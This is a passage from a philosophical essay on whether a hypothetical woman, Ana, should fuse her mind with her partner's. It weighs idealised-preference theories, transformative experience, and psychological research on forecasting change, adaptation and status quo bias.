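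Lewis calls the theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of people's attitudes. People can still be wrong about what is valuable, since they can be wrong about how they would respond to something they have not encountered. The theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if people had been differently disposed, but Lewis admits that "it comes too close for comfort".

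A fully informed person also has different needs from an ignorant one. A post on the forum LessWrong that crazy88 co-wrote gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. He has good reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of him would have no need to, because he would already know. To avoid this problem, Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what his informed self would want his actual self to want. A fully informed Ana would learn nothing from a trial month of fusion, but she might still want the actual Ana to have one.

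*Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) applies Lewis's theory to ways of living that nobody has tried. Transhumanists think people should be able to use technology to overcome some of their biological limits. Bostrom suggests that we may be as unable to imagine the lives of much more capable beings as chimpanzees are to understand human ambitions or philosophy. On Lewis's theory, parts of those lives could already be values for us, because we would want to want them if we knew them perfectly and thought as clearly as possible. If so, people could explore them without giving up their present values.

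This is a good answer to the complaint that a future value has no connection with anyone now. The connection would lie in people's present dispositions, which may include more than the values they could list. But Bostrom shows only that such values are possible. He asks what Beethoven and Goethe might have become if they were still alive and healthy, and allows that they might be rigid old grumps who talk only about their youth. But they might also have reached a maturity we can barely imagine, so he concludes that there is a reason to find out. How strong that reason is depends on the risk involved, since permanent fusion could end Ana's separate life, while a few more symphonies would endanger nobody.

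### What would Ana want if she knew?

Applied to Ana, the theory gives a procedure with four steps:

1. Take Ana's character as it is today, including her love of private thought.
2. Acquaint her fully with life apart and with life in a fused mind, including the bad days.
3. Let her reflect on both as clearly as she can.
4. Ask whether she then wants herself to want fusion.

If a person who refuses fusion already values it without realizing it, fusion is already good for her, and her refusal rests on a mistake about her own values. Otherwise, it is not good for her, however glad the fused mind would be.

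With a mild link, Ana could go through all four steps and remain recognisably the same person. Feeling her partner's nerves before a speech might make her more patient with him, and she might be pleased with the change when she thinks about it. With complete fusion, the second step seems to undo the first, because she would lose her present character while getting to know the alternative.

Lewis addressed a similar puzzle in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), a paper about dispositions in general. In his example, a sorcerer is fond of a fragile glass and will make it unbreakable the moment anyone strikes it. The glass is fragile now, although it would not break if struck. Lewis's solution was roughly to ask what would happen if the glass kept its present inner structure when struck. By the same reasoning, Ana is disposed to value fusion only if her present make-up, kept in place while she gets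 to know fusion, would lead her to value it. If the implant made her glad by replacing that make-up, her gladness would be evidence of the implant's effects rather than of her own dispositions.

The theory also gives a better answer about the planter of 1780 than a list of his opinions would. Full acquaintance with slavery includes knowing what it is like to have one's children sold. Many planters who knew this as vividly as they knew their own griefs would presumably have wished they did not want to own anyone. But the theory cannot guarantee this result, since a cruel man might know exactly how his victims felt and enjoy it.

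### Would the adviser still be Ana?

The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that full information changes the person who receives it. Norlin (1995), reviewing her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes two objections concerning an "Ideal Advisor", the fully informed self whose wishes are supposed to determine what is good for the actual person.

One problem is that the actual person may not care about what her adviser cares about. Suppose someone freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must feel empathy to grasp fully how this hurts them. But if the person herself has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not move her. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. Likewise, an adviser who had learned to find privacy pointless might recommend fusion to Ana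 for reasons that mean nothing to her.

Rosati also objects that the adviser may be impossible. Someone can taste both liquorice and peach ice cream and compare them without becoming a different person. But to appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, she would have to be a different sort of person than to appreciate a life of determined insensitivity. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no stable personality from which to prefer either.

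Sobel's 2009 paper suggests a reply to the first objection. Visitors to a town ask locals where to eat, and they don't find the advice alien just because the locals know more. But they ask people they expect to share their tastes. A version of Ana who had spent a year with a mild link and still loved her private mornings would be a good adviser for the real Ana. A fused mind that had lost all interest in privacy would be a worse one, because it would no longer care about something she values.

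Norlin replies to the second objection by requiring the adviser to know less. Rosati's arguments count against an adviser who knows everything about each life, but not against one who knows only everything the actual person could know. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept such an account, and adds that Rosati has shown that an all-knowing adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

Limiting what the adviser knows is probably the best way to save the theory, but it takes away much of what Bostrom wanted from it. He suggested that some values are ours even though we lack the faculties to appreciate them. If the adviser may know only what Ana could come to know while remaining Ana, those values no longer count as hers. She could still learn what a mild link is like and remain Ana, and Bostrom thinks that a person survives more easily when technology adds capacities than when it takes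 them away. But the limited adviser might have no opinion on complete fusion.

### Can one person compare lives that exclude each other?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. Part of his argument was that some lives can be judged only from experience, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another as someone living it would. In his example, someone who has had first kisses with many people can no longer experience one as a person who has never kissed anybody would. A fully informed adviser would need to have all of these experiences, each unaffected by the others.

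The post that crazy88 co-wrote describes the solution Sobel considered most plausible, amnesia. The adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. Sobel thought this would fail too. Suddenly remembering a life, as someone who has lived a thousand others, may be nothing like living it. Recovering the memories might also drive her mad. If she stayed sane, she might have experienced lives so much better that she judged the actual person better off dead, much as someone might despair at the thought of living with severe brain damage. A fused mind with the memories of many people could judge Ana's single life the same way, even if that life were perfectly good.

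Ana also has more than one possible adviser. Her outlook at thirty differs from her outlook at sixty, so informed versions of her at those ages may give different advice. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a rule for weighing their opinions.

The LessWrong post borrows an idea of Bostrom's in reply. Many versions of Ana, each with a different history, could form a parliament where they vote and make trades. None of them would need amnesia, since each would know her own life from experience. But no member could compare her life with all the others from experience, and somebody would have to decide who gets a seat. If most possible lives drove Ana mad, a random selection would produce a mad majority. The post is about finding a practical way for an AI to learn what someone values, and a rough answer may be good enough for that, but it is less satisfying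 as a definition of what is good for Ana.

Another reply is that some pairs of lives have no ranking. One commenter in *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong discussion of Sobel's 1994 paper, says that a good account of well-being need not rank every pair of lives, just as a good definition of "bald" need not classify every head. If some informed Anas would choose fusion and others would choose separation, perhaps neither life is better for her. This seems to be the best answer to Sobel, because it keeps the verdicts on which all the informed Anas agree and gives up only the requirement that there always be a verdict.

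### Solitude first or sharing first

Versions of Ana who had learned exactly the same things could still disagree if they had learned them in a different order. Suppose Ana starts out giving solitude and closeness equal weight, and will spend one month alone in a cabin and one month with a mild link to her partner. To use invented numbers, the first month adds 3 to the weight of whatever it offers, because she comes to it with an open mind. The second adds only 1, because by then she judges it partly by what she has just learned to love.

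| Order | Weight of solitude | Weight of closeness | Idealised preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 5 | None yet |
| Solitude, then sharing | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 + 1 = 6 | Stay separate |
| Sharing, then solitude | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 3 = 8 | Keep the link |

The Ana who lived in the cabin first finds the link intrusive, while the Ana who lived with the link first finds the cabin empty. Each knows both lives and has made no error of fact or logic, and each can explain the other's preference as an effect of the order in which the other lived them.

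More experience might remove the difference. If the first attachment faded as Ana went back and forth, the two versions of her would gradually come to agree. But if each month added the same amount to both weights, the gap of 2 would remain. Complete fusion might also prevent her from going back and forth again.

One could instead look for the right order. Starting with solitude might seem fair because people begin life with separate minds, but a defender of fusion could answer that babies know company before they know solitude. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein, whom Sobel quotes, thinks that nobody can choose between ways of idealising without considering the results they give. Sobel disagrees, and gives the counterexample of a careful ice cream test, where the testers can vary the order of the flavours and have people cleanse their palates between them without knowing which flavour ought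 to win.

The test works for ice cream because a sip of water removes the last flavour. Sobel's own example of the first kiss suggests that nothing so simple would remove the effects of a month of shared thought. Varying the order would still be useful, because it would show which of Ana's preferences depend on it. In either order, she might reject a link that gave her migraines and want a switch to turn the link off. Those preferences would give her good guidance, but her preference between the cabin and the link would not. She would have to decide for herself how much she wants to share her mind with others.

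### Why should idealised preferences count at all?

David Enoch raised a more basic problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005). If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch has a good battery, because the time does not depend on the watch. But if the reading on the watch made it that time, the battery would not matter, since any reading would be correct. Lewis and others hold that people's responses make things valuable, and do not just help people detect what is already valuable. Enoch asks why they then need to improve, or idealise, those responses. Letting actual desires settle what is good would fit the spirit of their theory, but would give absurd results about pineapples and sweethearts. If they idealise only to avoid such results, they seem to rely on an independent standard of what is good.

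Sobel answers that an uninformed desire is not really for its object as it is. The woman wanted a happy marriage to a man who existed only in her imagination. Better information directs a desire at the real thing, and we can give someone that information without first deciding what she ought to want. In the ice cream test, the facts to get right are about how each flavour tastes, not which is best.

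Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that this did not solve the problem. But Sobel's answer still gives a good reason to correct Ana's picture of fusion. Suppose she refuses because she imagines the link as an endless phone call, when it would really be more like sitting beside someone in a quiet room. She would then be refusing something different from what the clinic offers.

However, his answer supports less idealisation than many of these theories contain. It justifies giving Ana an accurate idea of the link, but does not obviously justify making her calmer, more sympathetic or more consistent, since these changes alter how she responds to an accurate picture. A defender of fusion who says that a wiser Ana would accept must therefore explain whether "wiser" means better informed or just more inclined to share. Enoch concedes that his objection does not defeat theorists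 who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value, though they must defend their choice if they recommend a kinder or calmer judge.

### Discovery, standpoint or difference?

What Ana should conclude from idealised preferences depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral and other values are. Realists think there are facts about value that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, so people can discover new values. People in 1800 did not know that bacteria cause disease, and people now may not know that shared experience is a great good. Informed preferences would then be evidence of what is valuable, as a watch's reading is evidence of the time, and Enoch's puzzle would disappear because there would be independent facts for the preferences to reflect. If Ana reached opposite verdicts depending on the order of her experiences, at least one version of her would probably be mistaken,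 unless the two lives were equally good or could not be ranked.

Realism makes discovery possible, but Ana would still need a way to tell a discovery from a change of mind. One sign of a discovery would be that she could say what she had missed. If she reported after the link that she had mistaken her partner's tiredness for coldness for years, her new opinion would rest on something she had found out. But if she could report only that privacy no longer interested her, it would be hard to say what she had discovered.

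Constructivists think values are what follows from the standpoint of someone who has to decide how to act. On Sharon Street's version, what follows depends on what that particular person already values, so fusion could be good for Ana only if her own outlook, thought through, supported it. Korsgaard, a more Kantian constructivist, thinks some values follow from the standpoint of anyone who acts for reasons. If so, a few limits would apply to everyone, such as respect for a person who refuses the link, but they would leave many questions open. If nothing in Ana's outlook favours one order of experience over the other, a constructivist can say there is no answer until she chooses.

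Relativists allow that different verdicts on the same question can be correct for different people or societies. Dispositional theories may lead to this view, because people may be disposed to value different things even when they know everything relevant. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this lack of convergence a recurring problem for such theories. Lewis defines value by what "we" are disposed to value, so what counts as valuable depends heavily on who counts as one of us.

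This problem is immediate for fusion because nobody can fuse alone. Suppose that, after full reflection, Ana's partner would want complete fusion and Ana would not. Relativists can say that fusion is valuable for him and not for her, and that neither is mistaken. But the couple would still have to make one decision together. Since no judgment about the value of fusion would hold for both of them, they would have to decide by consent, and Ana's refusal would be enough to stop it.

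### Could a society aspire to fusion?

All of these views describe a judge who has already learned what she needs to know. The philosopher Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), asks how someone can act rationally while she is still learning. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class to learn to love music she cannot yet enjoy. The student cannot be acting on a full appreciation of the music, or she would not need the class. If she only wanted a good grade, she would be pursuing something she already valued, and would not care whether she learned to love music.

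Callard thinks the student acts on what she calls a proleptic reason, which anticipates a value that the person grasps only in part. The student knows her grasp is poor and treats her boredom as a sign that she has more to learn. She may use a grade or a treat to keep herself listening, but she hopes eventually to listen for the music's own sake. She judges her efforts by the standard of the person she is trying to become, and she does the work of becoming that person herself. This distinguishes aspiration from waking up after an operation with new tastes.

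Ana could aspire to greater closeness in this way. She already knows something of its value from good conversations with her partner. She could practise saying things she usually keeps to herself, then try a link that carries only moods. Each step might help her understand better what she wanted, and she could stop if she found she had been wrong. Aspiring to complete fusion would be much harder to make sense of, because the student hopes that she herself will love the music, whereas Ana might no longer exist to love the fused life.

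People can also be unclear about what they aspire to. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (2025), a paper about AI advisers meant to help users by their own standards, points out that a person's picture of who she wants to be may be vague, romanticised or contradictory, and that it often changes. It recommends an adviser that reasons together with the user and confronts her with gaps between her stated values and her behaviour. Ana's partner might do the same by asking her why, if she longs for perfect closeness, she turns her phone face down when he sits beside her.

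A whole society can do something like aspiring. The Pennsylvania legislators of 1780 declared a duty to extend freedom to others, but their law kept people already in slavery enslaved and made the children of enslaved mothers serve until they were twenty-eight. The legislators had committed themselves to a value they understood poorly, and later generations could criticise the law by the standard in its own preamble. A society that aspired to closer minds could likewise start with what people already understand about sympathy and shared work, fund reversible trials, and publish both failures and successes.

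But a society does not learn as a single person does. In Callard's class, the student who endures the boredom is also the one who may come to love the music. In a society, some people would endure the early, crude links and others would enjoy the later ones, while many would never want any link. Children who grew up with links would have the values their parents had been working towards without having aspired to them. So a society could reasonably aspire to understand fusion better through volunteers who can stop, but the volunteers' aspiration would not justify treating everyone else as students who have not yet learned to like the music.

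## Can anyone judge fusion before experiencing it?

Ana cannot practise being a fused mind the way she can practise telling her partner more. The philosopher L. A. Paul set out the current version of this kind of problem in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. A transformative experience, in her sense, teaches a person something they could not have learned without it and also changes what they care about. When you taste durian, an example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience*, you find out what the fruit is like and whether you enjoy it, but you keep your old goals. Becoming a parent teaches you what parenthood is like and also changes what you care about.

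Paul (2019) imagines an invitation from Dracula to become a vampire. A friend who has already accepted explains that no human can know what being a vampire is like. You could learn everything a human can learn about vampires and still lack the information that seems to matter most.

Nyholm suggests that fusion would be transformative too, and complete fusion seems to fit the definition easily. Ana has never felt anyone else's experience as her own, and the procedure might leave her unable to see why anyone would want private thoughts.

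Paul thinks this undermines the usual way of making a rational choice, which is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. Suppose the clinic tells Ana that seven fusions in ten go well. Her calculation would be:

Expected value of fusing = 0.7 × (value of a fused life that goes well) + 0.3 × (value of one that goes badly)

The clinic can supply the 0.7 and the 0.3, but the two values depend largely on what the lives are like to live, so Paul would say that Ana cannot assign those values.

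### Choosing to find out

Paul's solution is for Ana to ask instead whether she wants to discover what a fused life is like and who she would become. She can then choose rationally based on a wish she has now, accepting for the sake of the discovery if she wants it and refusing if she doesn't.

But curiosity seems a poor reason for a decision that affects other people. Someone who had a child just to learn what parenthood is like would be neglecting the child's interests, and Ana has a partner and a dying father to consider. Paul could answer that this is a moral objection, which would apply equally to any self-interested choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Callard has a different objection, that a wish for discovery gives no way to value one discovery above another. Ana would also discover a new life by having a baby or entering a convent,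 so the wish for discovery gives her no reason to prefer fusion.

Curiosity is a fair reason for Ana to try a mild link for a month, but a weak reason to fuse completely, because she may no longer exist as a separate person to discover what fusion is like.

### What can Ana know in advance?

Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates our ignorance. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, though nobody can describe it. It would be rational to look, so people can sometimes know the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Paul replies that a person who relies on other people's ratings is not choosing authentically, because she has not valued the experience for herself. This standard seems too strict, since people take advice about jobs and cities without giving up their own judgement.

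The box is also less helpful because it pleases everyone by stipulation, and fusion might not. In an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss, half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural does not know that her own chance of finding it miraculous is a half. The first people to volunteer for fusion would probably be unusually keen on company, so if nine in ten of them were glad they had fused, Ana could not conclude that she had a 90 per cent chance of being glad too.

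She could also reason from similar experiences. Elizabeth Harman argues that looking after a much younger sibling is some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul answers that anyone who has learned what parenthood is like in this way has already had the transformative experience, so parenthood would not transform her. This reply preserves Paul's definition, but fewer real choices then meet it. Fusion probably still does, because living with someone for years teaches little about what it is like to feel their toothache. The replies to Paul are least convincing when someone gains or loses a whole sense, and fusion is more like that than like caring for a young relative.

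Nathaniel Sharadin's reply is more useful to Ana. He points out that parenthood involves much more than feelings. Parents have less money and less sleep, and people can know this beforehand. Ana can similarly learn how a fused life is structured without knowing how it feels. She can ask whether any thought stays private, whether either partner can break the link, who decides when they disagree, and what happens when one body dies.

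Ana's main reasons for refusing concern this structure. If the clinic tells her that every thought will be shared, she knows she will lose her privacy, just as a buyer can see from the plans that a house has no doors. She does not know how much she would mind after ten years, but she values privacy for more than the pleasant feeling it gives her, so this gap in her knowledge affects only part of her decision.

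Nomy Arpaly attributes much of the rest to our poor imaginations. Few people have considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold before it reached the stomach, though they could work this out without being a giraffe. Someone planning a fusion could likewise work out that one body may be hungry while the other has just eaten, or that one may need to sleep during the other's job interview.

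### When people will not imagine a different morality

People sometimes have trouble imagining another way of life because they reject its morality. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. Readers will accept a story with dragons in it, but they resist some moral claims. The philosopher Kendall Walton gives the example of a narrator who says that a mother was right to kill her baby because it was a girl. Most readers will not accept this even as part of the fiction, and conclude instead that the narrator is wicked.

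Philosophers disagree about whether readers in such cases are unable or unwilling to imagine what the author asks them to. Either could happen with fusion. A novelist might describe a happy town where nobody has a private thought, and readers might keep waiting to learn what had gone wrong.

Danaher accepts that this makes future values harder to study, but not impossible. Historians of science can work out what it was like to believe that the Sun goes round the Earth without believing it themselves. He adds that people might even come to feel some attachment to a foreign morality by taking a value they already hold to its extreme, such as caring equally about all sentient life. Ana might start from her concern for her partner and imagine it without limits.

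Describing a morality is still easier than judging it fairly. Readers are right to resist Walton's narrator, but those who resist the town without privacy may be reacting to its strangeness. So when Ana feels resistance, she should look for the reason behind it. If she finds one, such as the danger that somebody could control a mind with no private thoughts, she can assess that reason directly.

### Would a trial settle the matter?

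Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about such decisions before Paul did, thought people could at least make them reasonably. Someone unsure about marriage might first live with her partner, which makes the change less abrupt and leaves a way out. Danaher and Petersen give similar advice about fusion.

After a month of sharing moods, Ana will know much more about sharing moods, but perhaps little about having no separate point of view. A couple can learn a lot about marriage by living together because daily life is mostly the same in both, but daily life in mild fusion may be nothing like daily life in complete fusion.

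Knowing that a trial will end could also change how it feels. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) followed patients whose bowel surgery had recently left them with an external bag. Over six months, life satisfaction rose among those whose condition was permanent but not among those who might have it reversed. Patients who expect a reversal may have less reason to adapt. If links work the same way, a short trial could make Ana underestimate how well she would adapt to a permanent one. That would not be a good argument for making the link permanent, because people can also adapt to a bad situation they can no longer leave.

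### What could a fused mind tell her?

Suppose the clinic introduces Ana to a fused mind that used to be two of its patients. It remembers both earlier lives and says it is glad to have fused. This testimony seems better than that of Dracula's friend, since the fused mind may still remember everything about being separate.

A fused mind could correct factual mistakes that someone considering fusion had made about fused life, and tell her which of its own earlier worries came true. If it said it was glad to have fused, that would be harder to interpret, because she would expect to hear this whether fusion improved people's lives or merely changed their standards.

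Some invented numbers show how little one glad report might be worth. Ana begins by thinking the two explanations equally likely. If fusion improves lives, 95 per cent of fused minds will say they are glad. If it only changes their standards, 90 per cent will. After one glad report, the probability that fusion improves lives is:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51

Her confidence has risen from 50 to 51 per cent. A thousand more reports would not help much if they could all have the same cause, such as an implant that makes people content. She would learn more from complaints, since a mind altered to be content would be less likely to make them.

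Ana might prefer to ask people who had used a mild link and then given it up, but they could disagree with current users even if both groups were honest. In 2006 Smith and colleagues compared people living with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for the bowel, with people whose colostomies had been reversed. The former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did. The current patients may have adjusted their standards, or the former patients may have forgotten how well they coped. Ana would have the same trouble interpreting a disagreement about the link, and for complete fusion there might be nobody who had returned.

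### How well do people foresee their own values?

People's values change over the years, even without a brain implant. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied whether people expect this. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a popular television show. Some participants reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the recollections of 40-year-olds.

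| Subject | Participants | What they answered |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7,519 | A short test, as they would have completed it ten years ago or would in ten years' time |
| Values | 2,717 | How important ten basic values, such as success and security, were or would be to them |
| Preferences | 7,130 | Whether their best friend and their favourite food, music, hobby and type of holiday had changed or would change |

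In each case, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap in values and preferences was smaller among older participants but still present in those over 50. Quoidbach and colleagues call this the end of history illusion, because people seem to think they have finally become who they will always be.

In a smaller study of 170 adults, some named their favourite band and said what they would pay now to see it in ten years. Others named their favourite band of ten years ago and said what they would pay to see it that week. The first group offered 61 per cent more. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, doubts that this comparison was fair, because people know whether their old favourites went on to make bad albums but can still hope that their present ones will not.

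Jarrett mainly criticizes the study for comparing predictions with memories instead of measured change. The older people may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule this out for personality with a separate survey that tested 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the two tests was 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. The figure was almost the same for recalled change, 0.51, and 0.65 for predicted change. So people seemed to remember roughly how much they had changed but to predict too little change. However, the two surveys used different personality tests, and Quoidbach and colleagues had no such check for values, which matter most for Ana.

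Another problem is that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose everyone now scores 5 for sociability, and in ten years half will score 6 and half will score 4. If each person's best guess is 5, the average predicted change is zero and the average real change is one point, although nobody has made a mistake. Quoidbach and colleagues partly addressed this by asking another 1,163 people only how much they had changed or would change "as a person". Those looking ahead still predicted less change than those looking back reported, but this result again depends on memory.

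Later researchers did follow the same people over time, though they measured life satisfaction instead of values. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used three waves of an American survey, about nine years apart, with 2,390 participants. Of these, 37.7 per cent predicted the amount of change correctly, 26.4 per cent expected too much and 35.9 per cent expected too little. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people do not underestimate change.

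Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same survey. They argued that averages hide individual changes, just as the average height of the lifts in a skyscraper stays about the same while every lift moves. In their analysis of 3,909 people, experienced change exceeded predicted change by about 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Busseri and Harris (2020) restated their finding in reply.

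The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Most people either predicted accurately or expected too much change, but among those who were wrong, more expected too little change than too much. The average error was small. Some of it may not be an illusion, because the problem about direction applies here too, and because people's answers vary with their mood, which makes real change look larger than it is.

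More recent work suggests that the pattern appears in childhood and depends partly on culture. *Forever young* (2024) reports it in 256 children aged 4 to 11, but another 83 children did not show it when they judged other people. Haas and Omura (2022) found a larger gap between past and predicted change among Americans than among Japanese participants, and the Americans tended to remember their past more negatively.

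This is decent evidence that Ana may overestimate how fixed her love of privacy is. She might make a better forecast by asking what usually happens to people like her. But these studies concern ordinary change over a decade, and none measured how well people foresee the effects of a single drastic event. They also give her no reason to expect change in any particular direction, so she could come to care about privacy even more.

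### Do outsiders misjudge unfamiliar lives?

Research on disability comes closer to Ana's situation, because it compares outsiders' views of a life with the views of the person living it. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with serious and lasting disabilities, 54.3 per cent rated their quality of life as good or excellent, although many outsiders assume such lives are miserable. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the disability paradox. Their interviews alone could not measure how wrong outsiders were, and a large minority of interviewees did not rate their lives so highly.

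Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) compared patients and healthy people more directly. They gave handheld computers to 49 patients on kidney dialysis and 49 healthy people, and prompted both groups to record their mood many times over a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy. The healthy participants predicted that they would be much less happy on dialysis than the patients actually were. This design avoids much of the trouble with general ratings, where "good" may mean something different to a patient than to someone who has never been ill.

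Other evidence suggests that outsiders are partly right. Lucas (2007) used two large national surveys to follow 679 Germans and 272 Britons from before they became disabled until years afterwards. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little. Lucas compared people with their earlier selves, which Albrecht and Devlieger could not do. How far people adapt probably depends on the condition, on the help they get, and on whether researchers ask about their mood or about their life as a whole.

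Outsiders may misjudge another person's life because they think mainly about what that person has lost. Someone imagining life on dialysis pictures the machine and forgets that patients still have lunch with friends. Ana may picture every moment of a fused life as an invasion of her privacy, although much of it might be spent cooking or looking for the keys. She should therefore expect fusion to feel less dreadful than she imagines.

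This does not give her a reason to want it. Patients can be cheerful on dialysis and still hope for a new kidney, so living happily in some condition is different from preferring it. Some disabled people do see their condition as no worse than other ways of living, and many deaf people value the community that deafness gives them. We also cannot tell from average moods whether a preference that someone forms by adapting to a condition should count in its favour.

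### Do people just prefer what they have?

Ana's dislike of fusion might also be mere status quo bias. Jack Knetsch showed a similar effect in 1989 with coffee mugs and chocolate bars. When students could choose freely, 56 per cent took the mug. Among those given a mug and then offered chocolate in exchange, 89 per cent kept the mug. Among those given chocolate first, 90 per cent kept the chocolate. The students' tastes cannot explain this difference, because Knetsch assigned the gifts without regard to what each student preferred.

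Felipe De Brigard looked for the same bias in reactions to a thought experiment by Robert Nozick. Nozick had imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, and he expected most people to refuse it. Many philosophers concluded that people want more from life than pleasant experiences. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), De Brigard reversed the story by asking students to imagine learning that their whole life had come from such a machine, and that they could stay connected or leave.

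If people mainly wanted contact with reality, most should have left. But when he told them nothing about their real life, 46 per cent chose to stay. When he told them they were really rich artists in Monaco, 50 per cent stayed, and when they were really prisoners, 87 per cent did. The prison version is weak evidence of status quo bias, because people might stay to avoid prison without being attached to the life they have. The Monaco version is stronger evidence, since half the students turned down both wealth and reality to keep a familiar life.

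Dan Weijers (2014) agreed that the bias matters but thought De Brigard's stories had not removed it, since the students might simply have preferred the lives they knew. In his own survey, 84 per cent refused Nozick's original offer. He then described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, so that neither was the status quo. Asked which would be best for the stranger, participants split almost evenly. But this story also removed the participants' own friends and families from the choice, so status quo bias may not explain the whole difference. Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that a majority still refused Nozick's machine, but that people were more willing to take a pill with similar effects, which suggests some of them object to the tank and the wires.

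### Would people who shared minds want to share less?

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a general check for status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, we can ask her whether it would be good to reduce it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she believes the present amount is about the best possible, and she should explain why. If she can't, we should suspect status quo bias.

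To apply the test to fusion, we have to choose a quantity. The amount of experience that people share directly is a poor choice because it is already zero for nearly everyone and can't be reduced. Someone who opposes adding lead to lead-free drinking water doesn't need to explain why she doesn't want less lead. A better choice is how well people know each other's minds. Most people would hate a drug that made faces and voices harder to read. If they also oppose any device that would make other minds easier to read, they should explain why evolution and custom happen to have given them the right amount of insight into other minds.

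Ana could explain that she values being able to choose whether to reveal a feeling or hide it, as she usually can now. A drug that hid her feelings from everyone or a link she could not switch off would remove that choice. This is a good reason to reject complete fusion, but a weak reason to reject a link she controls, which would give her another way to reveal things.

Suppose a people had always felt some of each other's sensations, and a surgeon offered to seal each mind off. Many would probably refuse with horror, much as Ana refuses to be joined, and might think of a sealed mind as we think of solitary confinement. If both peoples would keep whatever they were born with, some of the strength of each preference probably comes from familiarity, but this doesn't show which of them is better off.

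Conjoined twins are the nearest real case, though most share parts of a body and not experiences. The historian Alice Dreger found in *One of Us* (2004) that twins who grow up joined generally do not want to be separated. Ladan and Laleh Bijani, Iranian sisters joined at the head, were an exception. They wanted separate careers and died in 2003, at 29, during an operation to separate them. Other twins may prefer to stay joined because such surgery could kill them.

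Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant to answer people who think any change would be for the worse. In their example, a chemical in the water supply will lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors prevent this with a therapy that permanently raises it. Years later the chemical disappears, so people become cleverer than they were at the start. If nobody would want to undo the therapy then, there is a strong case that it would have been good even without the chemical.

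A version for fusion might begin with a virus that makes people unable to read emotions in faces. Doctors give everyone an implant that transmits moods. A generation later, the virus dies out, and people can read faces again as well as share moods. It can be hard to imagine wanting the implants removed after so many marriages and friendships have relied on them. If people would keep them, Bostrom and Ord's reasoning supports introducing them now.

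However, people might keep the implants only because removing them would be harmful. Suppose that surgery to insert or remove an implant lowers someone's well-being by 5 units, and the implant makes the rest of their life either 3 units better or 3 units worse.

| Effect of the implant | Result of putting it in | Result of taking it out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 better | 3 − 5 = −2 | −3 − 5 = −8 |
| 3 worse | −3 − 5 = −8 | 3 − 5 = −2 |

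All four results are negative. A perfectly unbiased person would refuse the implant if she lacked it and keep it if she had it, even if it was making her life worse. The double reversal test is therefore convincing only when the burden of switching is small compared with what is at stake. That might be true of a headset but not of complete fusion, where separation could destroy the fused mind and might not bring back the people who entered it.

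Risks can also differ between the two directions, since people who have lived with implants for thirty years know their side effects and people considering their first one do not. Attachment to what one has can also be reasonable in itself, as Cohen argued about valuable things in general. A mother can reasonably refuse to exchange her son for a more talented boy, even if Knetsch's students were perhaps mistaken to hold on to their mugs.

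### Doubt applies to hopes as well as fears

Someone who wants to fuse is no better at forecasting than someone who refuses. In Harris and Busseri's survey, participants rated their lives at 7.98 out of 10 on average and expected 8.20 in ten years, but the actual average ten years later was 7.94. Younger and middle-aged people in particular expected improvements that did not happen. Ana's partner, who dreams of perfect closeness, may be picturing the best evenings of a fused life and forgetting the dull ones, just as Ana pictures only the intrusions.

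These findings should lower Ana's confidence that she would hate being fused, but they give her no reason to want it. She has good grounds to stop treating her disgust as evidence and to consider a cheap, removable link. Her objection to losing all private thought and any way of leaving is different, because it depends on facts about the arrangement that she can check before agreeing.

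## Does it count in favour of fusion that people would prefer it afterwards?

Ana cannot be sure how she would feel about being fused, but suppose the clinic had a test that could predict it perfectly. On a scale up to 10, where 5 means indifference, she now rates staying separate at 8 and fusing with her partner at 2. The fused mind would rate staying separate at 3 and fusing at 9. These numbers are invented. Most rules for such choices assume that the fused mind would still be Ana, but the numbers don't settle whether it would.

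| | Staying separate | Joining |
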